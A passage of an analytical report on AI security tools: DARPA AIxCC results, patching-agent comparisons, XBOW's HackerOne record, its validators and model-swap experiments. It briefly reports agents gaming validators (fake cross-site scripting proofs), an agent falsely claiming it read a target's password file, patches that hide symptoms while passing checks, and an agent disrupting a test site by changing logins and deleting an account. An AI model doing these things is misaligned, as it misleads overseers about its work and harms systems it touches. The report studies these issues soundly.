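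Penalties for wrong submissions decided second place. RoboDuck led Buttercup 227.0 points to 220.0 before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points to Buttercup's 0.6. Buttercup therefore finished second, 8.7 points ahead, and won $3 million, while RoboDuck won $1.5 million for third. RoboDuck's errors came mostly in bursts on a few challenges, so they may reflect a problem with its submission strategy more than weak bug-finding.

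A low score could therefore mean that a system lacked ability, crashed or followed a poor strategy, and the logs are not good enough to tell these apart. A high score is better evidence of ability, because a system needs working techniques to earn it. RoboDuck earned the most points for Java PoVs, 31.6 to Atlantis's 27.0, even though it dropped out of contention partway through.

### Comparison with a plain fuzzer

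To find out how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues ran a plain parallel fuzzer, with no language model, on the fuzz targets that led to planted bugs. The fuzzer had 16 processor cores and up to six hours per fuzz target. They ran it three times and counted a bug as found if any run found it.

The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 bugs, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java programs take more complicated inputs, and many of their planted bugs cause hangs or use up memory, which a fuzzer handles poorly.

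By this measure, only Atlantis and BugBuster clearly beat the fuzzer, with 43 and 41 accepted PoVs. RoboDuck equalled it, and the other four had fewer. The comparison favours the fuzzer, which ran only where a bug was known to exist, had three runs and did not share its machines with dozens of other jobs. However, the competitors' totals may include some real bugs as well as planted ones.

Together, the competitors found 22 of the 29 planted bugs that the fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of them.

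Fifteen of the 22 bugs were in challenges that supplied a recent code change. A model can read the change, guess what is wrong with it and write an input aimed at that code. Other bugs were behind conditions that defeat random changes to an input, such as compressed data or a complex file format. Models can often work out from the code what input is needed.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the models. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain consisted largely of basic fuzzing and models, and each found several bugs that the fuzzer had missed. Atlantis and BugBuster also used directed fuzzing, a conventional way of steering a fuzzer towards chosen code, but in the code-change challenges it found no bugs that systems without it had missed.

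This comparison does not measure the effect of the harness, because the baseline has no model. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether Claude Code or another ordinary coding agent could find the bugs. The results show that models and fuzzers together find more bugs than a fuzzer alone, but a generic harness with access to a fuzzer might have found many of the same 22 bugs.

#### Bugs lost to the systems' own machinery

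Several systems missed bugs that the plain fuzzer could find, often because of a part meant to make the systems more reliable. One bug in the Linux component systemd appears only the second time the program runs. The organisers ran each PoV 100 times, but some systems ran theirs once and discarded a valid PoV because it caused no crash.

Removing duplicates caused similar losses. Five planted bugs were in the same function of the networking program shadowsocks and differed only by line number, so systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as one. Another bug required a particular sanitizer, which several teams had included, but only Buttercup handled the bug correctly.

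In the final, validators and filters removed real findings as well as false positives, and a count of false positives would not show this loss.

### Comparison with an ordinary coding agent

For patching, Zhang and colleagues compared a generic harness, Claude Code, with MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent from Atlantis that searches code by its structure. They gave both agents all 63 bugs, each with a working PoV and the crash report. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could produce up to three patches in each of three runs.

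| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harness | Generic | Purpose-built |
| Bugs with a patch that passed automatic checks | 53 | 57 |
| Bugs patched correctly after expert review | 33 | 31 |
| Patches that passed the checks but were wrong | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |
| Model cost | $119.53 | $221.69 |

With the same model, tasks and number of attempts, the specialised agent, MultiRetrieval, fixed 2 fewer bugs than Claude Code, a difference of about 3 percentage points. Together they fixed 36 bugs: 28 were fixed by both, 5 only by Claude Code and 3 only by MultiRetrieval. If either agent were equally likely to be the one to fix each of those 8 bugs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 73% of the time. The two performed about equally well, but MultiRetrieval cost nearly twice as much.

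On the automatic checks alone, MultiRetrieval would have led by four bugs, but its lead disappeared when two experts read the patches. Comparing patching harnesses without human review could therefore produce the wrong winner.

MultiRetrieval is only a small part of Atlantis, so this result does not show that a complete purpose-built system is no better than Claude Code. The seven competitors together patched 16 bugs that neither agent could fix. They did better on bugs where the crash report was misleading or where an obvious fix would have changed what the program did.

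But the 16 bugs are the combined result of seven systems, which used many models. The organisers' logs include Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are newer than the model the two simple agents used. Some of the extra patches probably came from better models or from more attempts.

Atlantis on its own had 31 patches accepted, two fewer than Claude Code. But Atlantis had to find the bugs first, and had accepted PoVs for only 43. Its patching rate was 72% on those bugs, compared with 52% for Claude Code on all 63. The rates are hard to compare because the bugs Atlantis found were probably easier to fix than the rest.

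The competitors also failed to patch 9 bugs that at least one simple agent fixed. One was a Wireshark bug that MultiRetrieval could fix in the laboratory. Atlantis, which contains MultiRetrieval, failed to patch it in the final because it allowed only 30 minutes per bug, and building Wireshark took most of that time.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied the fuzzer and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. A rough calculation supports this. At Atlantis's average of about 1.9 points per PoV, the fuzzer's 34 bugs would earn about 63 points. Each accepted patch would add about 9 more, including the points for pairing it with its PoV. The system would need about 16 accepted patches to pass RoboDuck's 210.7 points. The simple agents patched about half of the bugs, so 16 of 34 is realistic.

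### What a PoV cannot check

A patch that stops the crash may still be wrong. Some patches from Claude Code and MultiRetrieval failed expert review, for several reasons.

Some patches removed a bug's symptom but not its cause. For bugs that made a program loop forever, the agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions instead of correcting the loop. Other patches blocked one way of triggering the bug but not another. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, an error the project's tests did not cover. One patch introduced a memory leak.

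The better competitors had lower error rates. About 16% of Atlantis's counted patches and 21% of Buttercup's were wrong. None of Artiphishell's 11 were wrong, but it submitted few patches and first fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. The more accurate systems all used at least one extra check, such as testing with several PoVs, fuzzing after the patch, or having a model review its own work. This suggests that extra verification helps with patches but doesn't prove it, because each system also chose which patches to submit and worked on a different set of bugs.

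Later work found similar error rates. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that researchers reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found 20% to 40% of them wrong, though all had passed every automated check. Combining patches from several systems and selecting the one most likely to be correct did at least as well as the best single system.

Another weakness of PoVs is that they can confirm a bug but cannot rule one out. The organisers sent out 13 reports from a static analyser, five of them false. Systems that waited for a matching PoV could not reject false reports. Atlantis gave verdicts on eight reports and got two wrong because it wrongly matched PoVs to false reports. BugBuster used a model to judge all 13 and got 10 right.

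### What the released systems have found since

All seven teams published their code, but few people could use it at first. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that every system depended on the competition's cloud set-up, which the organisers had shut down. One system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines.

Chin and colleagues, some of whom were on Team Atlanta, built OSS-CRS, a framework that runs cyber reasoning systems on one computer. They moved the three main bug-finding parts of Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, into it and left out some others, including a module that solves for inputs mathematically. That module had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the competition. This is one of the few published figures for how much a single part contributed.

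The reduced Atlantis ran on eight open-source projects for up to 24 hours each, with $50 of model credits per project. It found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, at a model cost of at most $40 per bug, excluding the cost of the computer. By publication, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs and confirmed one more, but had not yet responded about the other six.

Some of the eight projects had been fuzzed for years, so the new bugs suggest Atlantis can find bugs that conventional fuzzing misses. Chin and colleagues did not report how many of the 10 a plain fuzzer would have found in the same 24 hours, even though their framework includes one as a baseline.

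The totals have since grown. Woeste reports these results as of May 2026:

| Team | Vulnerabilities found | Response from maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 fixed |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, 10 in other software | Not given |

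FuzzingBrain, one of the simplest designs in the final, has the largest total. AI tools wrote more than 90% of its code, and it consists mostly of 23 strategies, each in its own Python script. Its results show that a system does not need Atlantis's elaborate engineering to find bugs that maintainers accept as real. The totals are not evidence that FuzzingBrain is better than Atlantis, because they depend on how many projects each team searched, how long it searched and which models it used.

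## XBOW on bug-bounty platforms

XBOW looks for flaws in running websites, often without seeing their source code, whereas the finalists in DARPA's contest worked on source code with fuzz targets supplied. In 2025 the company entered its system on HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and the system rose to the top of the rankings.

XBOW had started with web puzzles. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, by its founder (de Moor, 2024), describes a test on the same 104 puzzles that Dhakal and colleagues later used for coding agents. Five professional testers had 40 hours to solve them. XBOW solved 85% in 28 minutes. The most experienced tester also solved 85%, and the next best solved 59%. Together, the five testers solved 87.5%, about three puzzles more than XBOW. XBOW's result was impressive in August 2024, but Codex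 with GPT-5.5 has since done better on a repaired version of the set.

XBOW moved on to open-source web applications and then to HackerOne. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, explains that open-source applications tend to be smaller and simpler than the systems large companies run.

### From a target list to a report

HackerOne has hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than a start-up could test. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the company therefore built software to choose among them. Language models, with some help from staff, first read each programme's rules to work out which sites were open to testing. This step sometimes failed, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. The software then scored each site using signs such as login forms, the number of reachable pages, the underlying technology and protective filters.

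Large organisations often run many near-copies of the same site, such as test versions, and a flaw in one probably exists in the others. XBOW compared the text and screenshots of sites and grouped similar ones so that its agents could concentrate on distinct targets.

As XBOW describes its current product, the system maps a site's pages, inputs and login steps. A coordinator decides what to test and in what order, and can direct thousands of agents that work in parallel with a set of attack tools. The system sends each task to whichever model does best on it in the company's own tests, so one assessment may use several models. Another component checks every action before it runs to prevent damage to the target.

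In the earlier project on open-source applications, XBOW's agents attacked each application 100 times for each of up to four classes of flaw, according to *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025). One class was cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. Assigning one class to an agent gives it a definite goal and makes its work easier to check, because each class has its own kind of proof.

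A finding then goes to a validator. On HackerOne, it also had to get past XBOW's security staff before submission.

### Why ordinary code does the checking

Dolan-Gavitt argues for strict validators with a standard example from medicine. In it, a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives far outnumber real cases. Vulnerabilities are also rare, so a model that judges most code correctly can still produce mostly false alarms.

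A model that can run commands can still report false findings. In one example, an agent reported that it had read a password file on the target, when it had actually read the one on its own machine. XBOW therefore requires the agent to supply evidence, which an ordinary program then tests.

When XBOW controls the target, it can hide a flag where no outsider should be able to reach it, so an agent that returns the flag has found a real flaw. On someone else's live site, the validator has to look for an effect of the attack instead. For cross-site scripting, it opens the page in a browser and checks whether the script ran on the right site. Checks for some other kinds of flaw, such as those that let an attacker read files on the server, let through more false positives on live sites.

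Unlike a conventional scanner with fixed tests, the agent can adapt its evidence to an unusual site. But the validator's designer has to decide how much evidence is enough. For a file-reading flaw, the validator could accept a single request that seems to return a system file, or it could require a working program that fetches any requested file. The stricter rule lets through fewer mistakes but misses more real flaws.

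Agents can also satisfy a validator without finding a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt describes three ways they beat the cross-site scripting check. In one, the agent submitted a web address that ran a script without involving the target site. Long random flags are much harder to fake.

No validator of this kind can determine whether the owner intended the behaviour. Some home storage devices, for example, deliberately let their users read any file. Business-logic flaws, where each step works as designed but the sequence allows something it shouldn't, are also hard to check automatically. XBOW now confirms findings in its established classes with fixed checks and labels the other classes as previews. In August 2025, Dolan-Gavitt did not think models could be trusted to check their own findings, though he expected that they might eventually become good enough.

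### How much a validator improves the reports

The value of a validator depends on the share of candidate reports that are real (r), the share of real reports it passes (t) and the share of false reports it passes (f).

**share of passed reports that are real = r × t / (r × t + (1 − r) × f)**

Suppose agents produce 1,000 candidate reports and 5% of them are real. A validator that passes 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones lets through 45 true reports and 19 false ones. About 70% of what it passes is real, compared with 5% before. All the numbers in this table are invented:

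| Candidates that are real | Real reports passed | False reports passed | Result from 1,000 candidates | Real after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 45 true, 19 false | 70% |
| 5% | 100% | 2% | 50 true, 19 false | 72% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.1% | 45 true, 1 false | 98% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 2% | 4.5 true, 19.9 false | 18% |

Rejecting more of the false candidates makes the final list much more accurate, but catching every real flaw barely helps. The last row repeats the medical example. The same validator produces a much less accurate list on well-protected sites, where fewer of the candidates are real.

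The more attempts an agent makes, the stricter its validator must be. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts on an application with no flaws and makes a false claim each time. If the validator passes 2% of such claims, independently each time, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. To keep that chance below 5%, the validator could pass no more than about one false claim in 2,000. Real agents often give up without claiming anything, which would lower the risk, but the example shows why a company that makes 100 attempts per class would want something better than a model's opinion.

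### The HackerOne record

XBOW reached first place on HackerOne's US ranking in June 2025. In August it announced that it had also come first on the global ranking for the second quarter.

By the June announcement, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The published outcomes add up to 1,044. The meanings below follow HackerOne's *Report States*.

| Outcome | Meaning | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
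| Resolved | The owner has dealt with the flaw | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged | The owner accepts the flaw as real but has not yet fixed it | 303 | 29% |
| New or pending | No final decision yet | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate | Someone had reported it already, or the owner knew | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | The information is valid but needs no action | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | The report shows no valid, reproducible problem | 36 | 3% |

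Programme owners had decided on 886 of XBOW's reports and accepted 433 of them, or 49%. Counting duplicates as correct, since most of them probably describe real flaws, raises the figure to 72%, and counting informative reports too raises it to 96%. These figures contradict the claim in XBOW's announcement that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

The highest figure is the fairest measure of the validators, whose job is to check whether an effect is real. It also agrees with the false-positive rate of 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw, that de Moor gave in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* The 49% is closer to a measure of how useful the reports were to recipients. XBOW points out that many of the informative reports came from programmes whose rules excluded certain flaws, such as those in other companies'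 software. Better reading of the rules, rather than a better validator, would have prevented some of these reports.

Over the previous 90 days, programme owners had rated 54 of XBOW's submissions as critical, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low severity. Two thirds were medium or low. These 885 reports are more than twice the number that owners had ever accepted, so they must include many that owners had rejected, marked as duplicates or not yet decided on. The 54 reports rated critical may therefore not all be confirmed critical flaws.

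### What earns a place in the ranking

HackerOne ranks researchers by reputation points. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a researcher gains 7 points when the programme owner accepts a report, gains none if the report is informative, and loses 5 if it is not applicable. A reward adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's usual payments.

An accepted report with one of the smallest rewards therefore earns 17 points, and one with a top reward earns 57. Four small finds earn more than one exceptional find, which suits a system that can test thousands of sites at once. Speed also matters, since a researcher who reports a flaw second earns at most 2 points. A fifth of XBOW's reports were duplicates of flaws that someone else had reported first.

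HackerOne measures severity separately, with a score called Impact. HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* defines it as the average reputation earned per reward, on a scale from 0 to 50. CyberScoop reports that XBOW scored about 17, close to the 15 points earned for a reward somewhat below a programme's average. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop that such tools excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. He thought they would struggle with flaws that require understanding an application's purpose.

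XBOW's earnings give a similar picture. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), a critique by a former security researcher who is building a company in the same field, puts XBOW's total earnings on HackerOne at less than $40,000 since February 2024. It also repeats a colleague's observation that cross-site scripting brought in 90% of XBOW's score. XBOW lists many other classes of vulnerability among its findings but gives no counts for them. In XBOW's open-source project, for which Dolan-Gavitt does give a breakdown, cross-site scripting made up about 52% of the 174 flaws reported. A heavy concentration in this class is therefore plausible, even if 90% is too high.

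The ranking is some evidence of XBOW's hacking ability. Owners accepted hundreds of its reports about live systems that other researchers were free to test, and a tool that produced mostly noise would have lost points. But XBOW's position also depended on its choice of programmes, its speed and its scale.

### What people did

XBOW calls the system fully autonomous, which is a reasonable description of the attack stage, but people were involved before and after it. Staff helped interpret programme rules, built the scoring system and decided which kinds of flaws to concentrate on. De Moor told CyberScoop that a user must give the system a web address and may add login details. Engineers treat a task that takes more than 100 attempts as a sign that the system needs adjusting.

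The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025) reports that HackerOne requires a person at the submitting company to vet AI findings before the affected organisation sees them. XBOW's security team reviewed every submission. XBOW has not published how many reports the team held back, so the outcomes above reflect the combined performance of the validators and the reviewers. Even after this review, staff later withdrew most of the 36 reports that ended up as not applicable. Withdrawing a report does not lower reputation, while a report that the owner rejects as not applicable lowers it by 5 points.

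HackerOne later separated companies from individuals in its rankings after complaints about comparing the two. Prins pointed out that XBOW had several people and venture funding behind it. The funding mattered because the system, as de Moor acknowledged, cost more to run than it had earned in rewards.

People were also the bottleneck in the open-source project. By August 2025, XBOW had reported 174 flaws there and had about 650 more issues waiting. Dolan-Gavitt says the hardest part to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them the reports.

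### Flaws in Microsoft's systems

XBOW stopped pursuing the HackerOne ranking in August 2025 and turned to testing customers' software before release. Some of the flaws it found later were much more serious. *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW* (Waisman, 2026) reports that Microsoft credited XBOW with finding one critical flaw in Microsoft's Devices Pricing Program and two more in Bing. All three allowed an attacker to run code on the affected system, and XBOW found them without access to the source code.

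These findings weaken the criticism that XBOW only produces large numbers of minor reports. They don't show how often it finds vulnerabilities this serious, because Waisman doesn't report the number of attempts, the cost or the model used.

XBOW is also not named among the leaders of Microsoft's own ranking, although three of the places for individual product groups are anonymous. Microsoft's *Congratulations to the top MSRC 2026 Q1 security researchers!* (2026) lists the top three researchers overall and in each of four product groups, based on cases the company assessed between January and March 2026. That ranking also used points. Microsoft's *From points to payouts* (2026) announced a change to ranking by money paid from July 2026, which should favour researchers who find a few valuable flaws over those who find many small ones.

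### No generic agent on the same targets

HackerOne provides only one of the two results needed to calculate a harness effect, because nobody ran Codex or a similar agent on the sites XBOW selected. XBOW also has not published how many sites it attacked without success or what the whole effort cost. Human competitors can't serve as the missing comparison, because they chose their own targets and many of them also use AI tools.

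XBOW could compare its system with an ordinary coding agent by dividing its selected sites between them at random, giving both the same model and budget, and having the same people review the reports without knowing which system wrote them. It could then repeat the test with XBOW's validators added to the coding agent, to show how much of any advantage came from checking and how much from coordination and tools.

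The nearest available evidence comes from two separate tests on the same pair of applications. Carettoni and Trummer, in *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, tested XBOW and its competitor Aikido in spring 2026. They work at the security consultancy Doyensec, which drew the applications at random from a list of 442. One was Fider, which collects feedback from users, and the other was Photoview, a photo gallery. Escape's *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark* later ran Claude Opus 4.8 on both without a specialised harness. The table gives the findings that reviewers judged to be real when the systems had access to the source code:

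| System | Fider | Photoview | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | 24 | 7 | Doyensec |
| Aikido | 17 | 32 | Doyensec |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 8 | Escape |
| Cascade (Escape's product) | 28 | 28 | Escape |

XBOW found more than three times as many flaws as Claude on Fider, and one fewer on Photoview. Seven of its findings on Fider had the same underlying cause, and if they count as one, its lead there shrinks from 17 to 11. Claude worked for about an hour on each application, while XBOW took about two days on Photoview and longer on Fider, partly because of crashes and restarts. Different reviewers judged the two sets of findings, and Doyensec could not see which models XBOW used.

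Escape's comparison of Cascade with Claude changes both the harness and the model, because Cascade sends different steps to different models. Escape says only the harness changes and attributes a roughly fourfold gain to the harness. Escape also sells Cascade, built one of the other test applications and judged the findings. Its result justifies running a proper experiment but can't replace one.

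Doyensec's study is more useful on precision. XBOW reported 32 findings on the two applications, and 31 were real, compared with 49 of 51 for Aikido. Aikido paid for the study, which makes XBOW's slightly better precision more believable. Both products often got severity wrong, usually by overstating it, and XBOW correctly rated the severity of only 68% of its real findings.

XBOW had high precision but reported only 31 of the 73 different flaws that the two products found between them. Carettoni and Trummer matched only seven findings across the products, though they suspected that a closer look would reveal more overlap. XBOW could use only one account per test, which made it harder to find flaws that let one user see another's data.

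XBOW's agent also disrupted Fider while testing it. It locked itself out by changing the login settings, and it deleted its own test account. On a site with real users, mistakes like these could be harmful.

### What unchecked reports cost the recipients

Validation also matters to the people who receive the reports. Elastic, a search-software company, received more than 1,390 bug bounty reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to its *Agents vs. agents* (2026). Elastic attributes the rise to language models, which let people write reports with almost no effort.

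A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to read a typical report, so 1,390 reports would take between 695 and 1,390 hours. That is roughly the work of one full-time engineer for the six months. Most of that time goes to reports that Elastic closes without action.

Elastic responded with its own AI agent, which costs about $2 per report. It analyses each report, and a separate review step challenges the analysis. The agent rejects about 70% of reports at this stage, even though HackerOne's AI has already filtered them. When it then tries to reproduce a reported flaw in an isolated copy of the software, it succeeds about half the time. Many of the failures involve old versions or behaviour that Elastic intended.

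The agent agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports. In tests on a smaller sample, its precision was 68%: people had rejected about a third of the reports it would have accepted. Elastic therefore leaves the final decision to a person. Its experience supports Dolan-Gavitt's preference for evidence over a model's judgment, although Elastic also found that a model given the product's rules can cheaply remove many bad reports.

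XBOW's reports appear to have wasted less of their recipients' time. Owners closed 28% of the reports they had ruled on, marking them informative or not applicable, while Elastic's agent rejects 70% of the reports it reviews. The figures come from different programmes and years, and XBOW's staff had reviewed its reports first, so the gap is only a rough indication of what careful checking achieves.

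In the invented example, recipients would need 500 to 1,000 hours to read all 1,000 candidates at Elastic's 30 to 60 minutes per report. They would need only 32 to 64 hours to read the 64 that pass the validator, but they would never hear about five real flaws.

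## Changing the model inside XBOW

XBOW has published many experiments on its company blog in which it keeps its own system but replaces the model inside it. These experiments measure a model effect, which is the success rate of a new model in XBOW minus that of an older one. XBOW has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the system, and developers have often given it early access to the models it tests.

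Most of the tests concern the part of XBOW called the solver. Ziegler (2025), in *Agents Built From Alloys*, explains that the solver receives a location on a website and a class of flaw to find and exploit there. At each step it runs a command, a script or one of XBOW's attack tools, then sees the result. XBOW stops it after 80 steps, because a fresh solver tends to do better than one that has built up false assumptions.

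The benchmark consists of open-source applications in which XBOW had already found a real flaw, each frozen at the vulnerable version. A model that misses 10% of the benchmark therefore misses 10% of the flaws that some version of XBOW found, which is a much easier standard than missing only 10% of all flaws.

The training data of newer models may also include descriptions of some of these flaws. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini reduced that risk in a similar experiment at Hacktron, an XBOW competitor, which they report in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*. They ran eight models in Hacktron's harness on 15 flaws in Fider, all fixed after the models' stated training cutoffs.

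### Two models taking turns

In mid-2025, XBOW's best solver used two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before each step, the harness picked one at random and sent it the whole conversation so far. Neither model was told about the other, and each treated all the earlier replies as its own. The solver made the same number of model calls as it would have with a single model.

Ziegler reasons that a hard target takes several good ideas, and that different models tend to produce different ones. If a task needs three ideas that Sonnet produces easily and two that Gemini produces easily, either model might fail alone. Alternating between them gives each a chance to supply the ideas the other misses.

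XBOW tested this by giving each task to two agents and counting it as solved if either succeeded:

| First agent | Second agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% |
| Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2% |
| Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4 | 57.5% |
| Mixture of both | Mixture of both | 68.8% |

One agent with each model solved 57.2%, and two agents that switched between the models solved 68.8%. Both arrangements used the same two models and the same step limit per agent. The 11.6-percentage-point difference is therefore close to a true harness effect, and it comes from a single rule about which model to call. It is slightly larger than MAPTA's lead over Codex on the web puzzles.

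The budgets were not exactly equal. Mixing models makes it more expensive to reuse a long prompt, because each provider has to store its own copy. SWE-bench (2025), a benchmark project for programming agents, tried switching models within a run and found that it cost about 30 cents per software task, which was between the costs of the two models.

Mixing helped only when the models were different enough. Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, and they had the lowest correlation (0.46) between the tasks each solved. Pairing two Anthropic models did no better than their average, and a much weaker partner could make the results worse. Ziegler reports that success rates rose from 25% to 40% and then 55% after XBOW adopted the idea. Stronger models came out over the same period, though, so the table is a better measure of what mixing contributed.

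### GPT-5 in place of the mixture

A month later, XBOW replaced the mixture with GPT-5. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, report these results:

| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks solved | 55% | 79% |
| Median steps to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives for file-reading flaws | 18% | 0% |
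| Share of the other set-up's findings that it also found | 23% | 70% |

XBOW also repeated a live demonstration it had given a week earlier at the Black Hat security conference, using real targets from HackerOne. With GPT-5, the same agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. Each set-up had only one short run, so the exact ratio could easily differ in a repeat.

The benchmark success rate rose from 55% to 79%, a large gain that amounts to a factor of 1.4. The share of tasks missed fell by about half, from 45% to 21%. A later post, *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026), says GPT-5 more than doubled performance on both benchmarks and real targets, which is more than the published figures support.

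A single attempt with GPT-5 also scored higher than two attempts with the mixture, 79% to 68.8%, if both figures come from the same benchmark, as the matching 55% suggests. Within a month, switching to a better model had improved XBOW's results more than the rule for combining the older models had.

#### The 70% and 23% figures

In a single run, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the older set-up had found, while the older set-up found 23% of those the GPT-5 agent had found. Neither percentage is a success rate measured against all the vulnerabilities on the targets, because that total is unknown.

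Suppose both figures describe the same pair of runs, and the older set-up found 100 vulnerabilities. GPT-5 would have found 70 of them, and since those 70 would be 23% of its own findings, it would have found about 304 in total, or three times as many as the older set-up. This could still fit with the doubling of targets, since one site can have several flaws. But the calculation doesn't work if XBOW pooled findings from several runs to make each list.

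GPT-5 also missed 30% of the flaws the older set-up had found. Some of that is probably chance, because the older set-up would not have found all the same flaws again. When Codex attempted the web puzzles a second time, it solved only 84% of those it had solved the first time. XBOW would need to publish results from repeat runs of each set-up to show how much of the 30% is due to the model.

The bias affects both set-ups, though, because each has an advantage on a list of its own successes. The wide gap between 70% and 23% is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 found more.

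#### False positives

For file-reading flaws, GPT-5 made almost twice as many findings and produced no false positives. A better model can therefore make reports more accurate even when the validator stays the same. With cross-site scripting, however, GPT-5 occasionally produced results that XBOW's validator wrongly accepted, and XBOW had to update the validator. A purpose-built harness needs this kind of maintenance when a new model produces invalid results that pass checks that worked for the old one.

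### Whether XBOW revealed a hidden ability

De Moor and Ziegler contrast their results with OpenAI's modest scores for GPT-5 and conclude that XBOW's platform brought out hacking ability that OpenAI's tests had missed. The claim is plausible because OpenAI had said its scores were likely lower bounds and that better scaffolding could raise them.

Both of XBOW's scores come from runs on its own platform, so the 24-point difference between them is due to the model and does not establish what the platform contributed. To measure that, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 in a generic harness on the same benchmark. OpenAI's results can't substitute for that run because OpenAI used different tasks and compared GPT-5 with o3, whereas XBOW compared it with Sonnet and Gemini.

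The same post contains a better argument for XBOW's claim. XBOW had also tried o3 and got little out of it. If o3 did much worse than GPT-5 in XBOW while the two were level in OpenAI's tests, XBOW's set-up showed a difference that OpenAI's did not. But either the harness or the tasks could explain this, and the post gives no score for o3.

De Moor and Ziegler's explanation suggests that GPT-5 succeeded because it suited the tasks. Early reasoning models did badly in XBOW because finding a flaw in a website takes exploration more than deduction. One agent running DeepSeek R1 thought for many minutes before sending its first request, then wrote an elaborate attack that got every address on the site wrong. GPT-5 combined exploration with planning, and could write long, correct sequences of commands that looked for information and acted on it in one step.

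A coding agent with a command line can use that skill too. Codex with GPT-5 solved about two thirds of XBOW's older puzzles, so much of GPT-5's ability was already visible in a generic harness. XBOW may still have improved on that result, as MAPTA seems to have done on those puzzles, but XBOW's figures do not show by how much.

XBOW later came close to running the missing comparison when it tried Anthropic's Mythos Preview both in Claude Code and in its own agents. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Ziegler (2026) says the two cases have to be treated separately because tools, prompts and orchestration materially affect the outcome. He doesn't give a benchmark score for Claude Code to compare with XBOW's.

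### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reports that in April 2026 GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities in XBOW's benchmark, compared with 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5 had missed only 21% in August 2025, so XBOW must have changed the benchmark or its scoring. Results from the two dates therefore can't be combined into one trend.

The 30-point improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 is also larger than the effect of giving GPT-5 the source code. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it.

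Some of the improvement is in skills that purpose-built harnesses are designed to supply. XBOW has a set of cases where an agent should give up, and GPT-5.5 carried on too long half as often as earlier GPT models or Opus. It also needed about half as many steps as the next best model to log in to a site. A model that is better at giving up when it should is likely to gain less from a planner like PentestGPT V2's.

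Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 on XBOW's benchmark. If Opus 4.6's 18% miss rate applies to this test, Mythos missed about 10%, roughly the same as GPT-5.5. When XBOW gave both Anthropic models the source code, Mythos missed 55% fewer than Opus 4.6. Ziegler concludes that Mythos's greatest strength is reading code.

XBOW made GPT-5.5 part of its product in June 2026. Ford (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*, announced that the model reduced missed vulnerabilities by 75% compared with GPT-5 and by 44% compared with Opus 4.6. These are the April results expressed as relative reductions. The miss rate was 40% for GPT-5, 18% for Opus 4.6 and 10% for GPT-5.5.

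#### Live site or source code

XBOW also tested Mythos with the source code but no access to the running site, and with the site but no source code. Losing the site hurt performance more, even though every flaw in the benchmark is visible in the code. The other models' performance dropped even more than Mythos's without the site.

Access to the site lets an agent try an attack, see what happens and correct it. This is especially valuable because a model passes only if it produces a working exploit. An agent without the site might identify the right flaw and still fail because of a small mistake that one test request would have exposed. If XBOW had scored the models on identifying the flaw, source code might have mattered more.

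However, the benchmark leaves out flaws that come from configuration or from how safe components are combined. Ziegler points out that many real vulnerabilities are of this kind. They are hard or impossible to see in an application's own code, so access to the site could help even more on customers' systems than on the benchmark.

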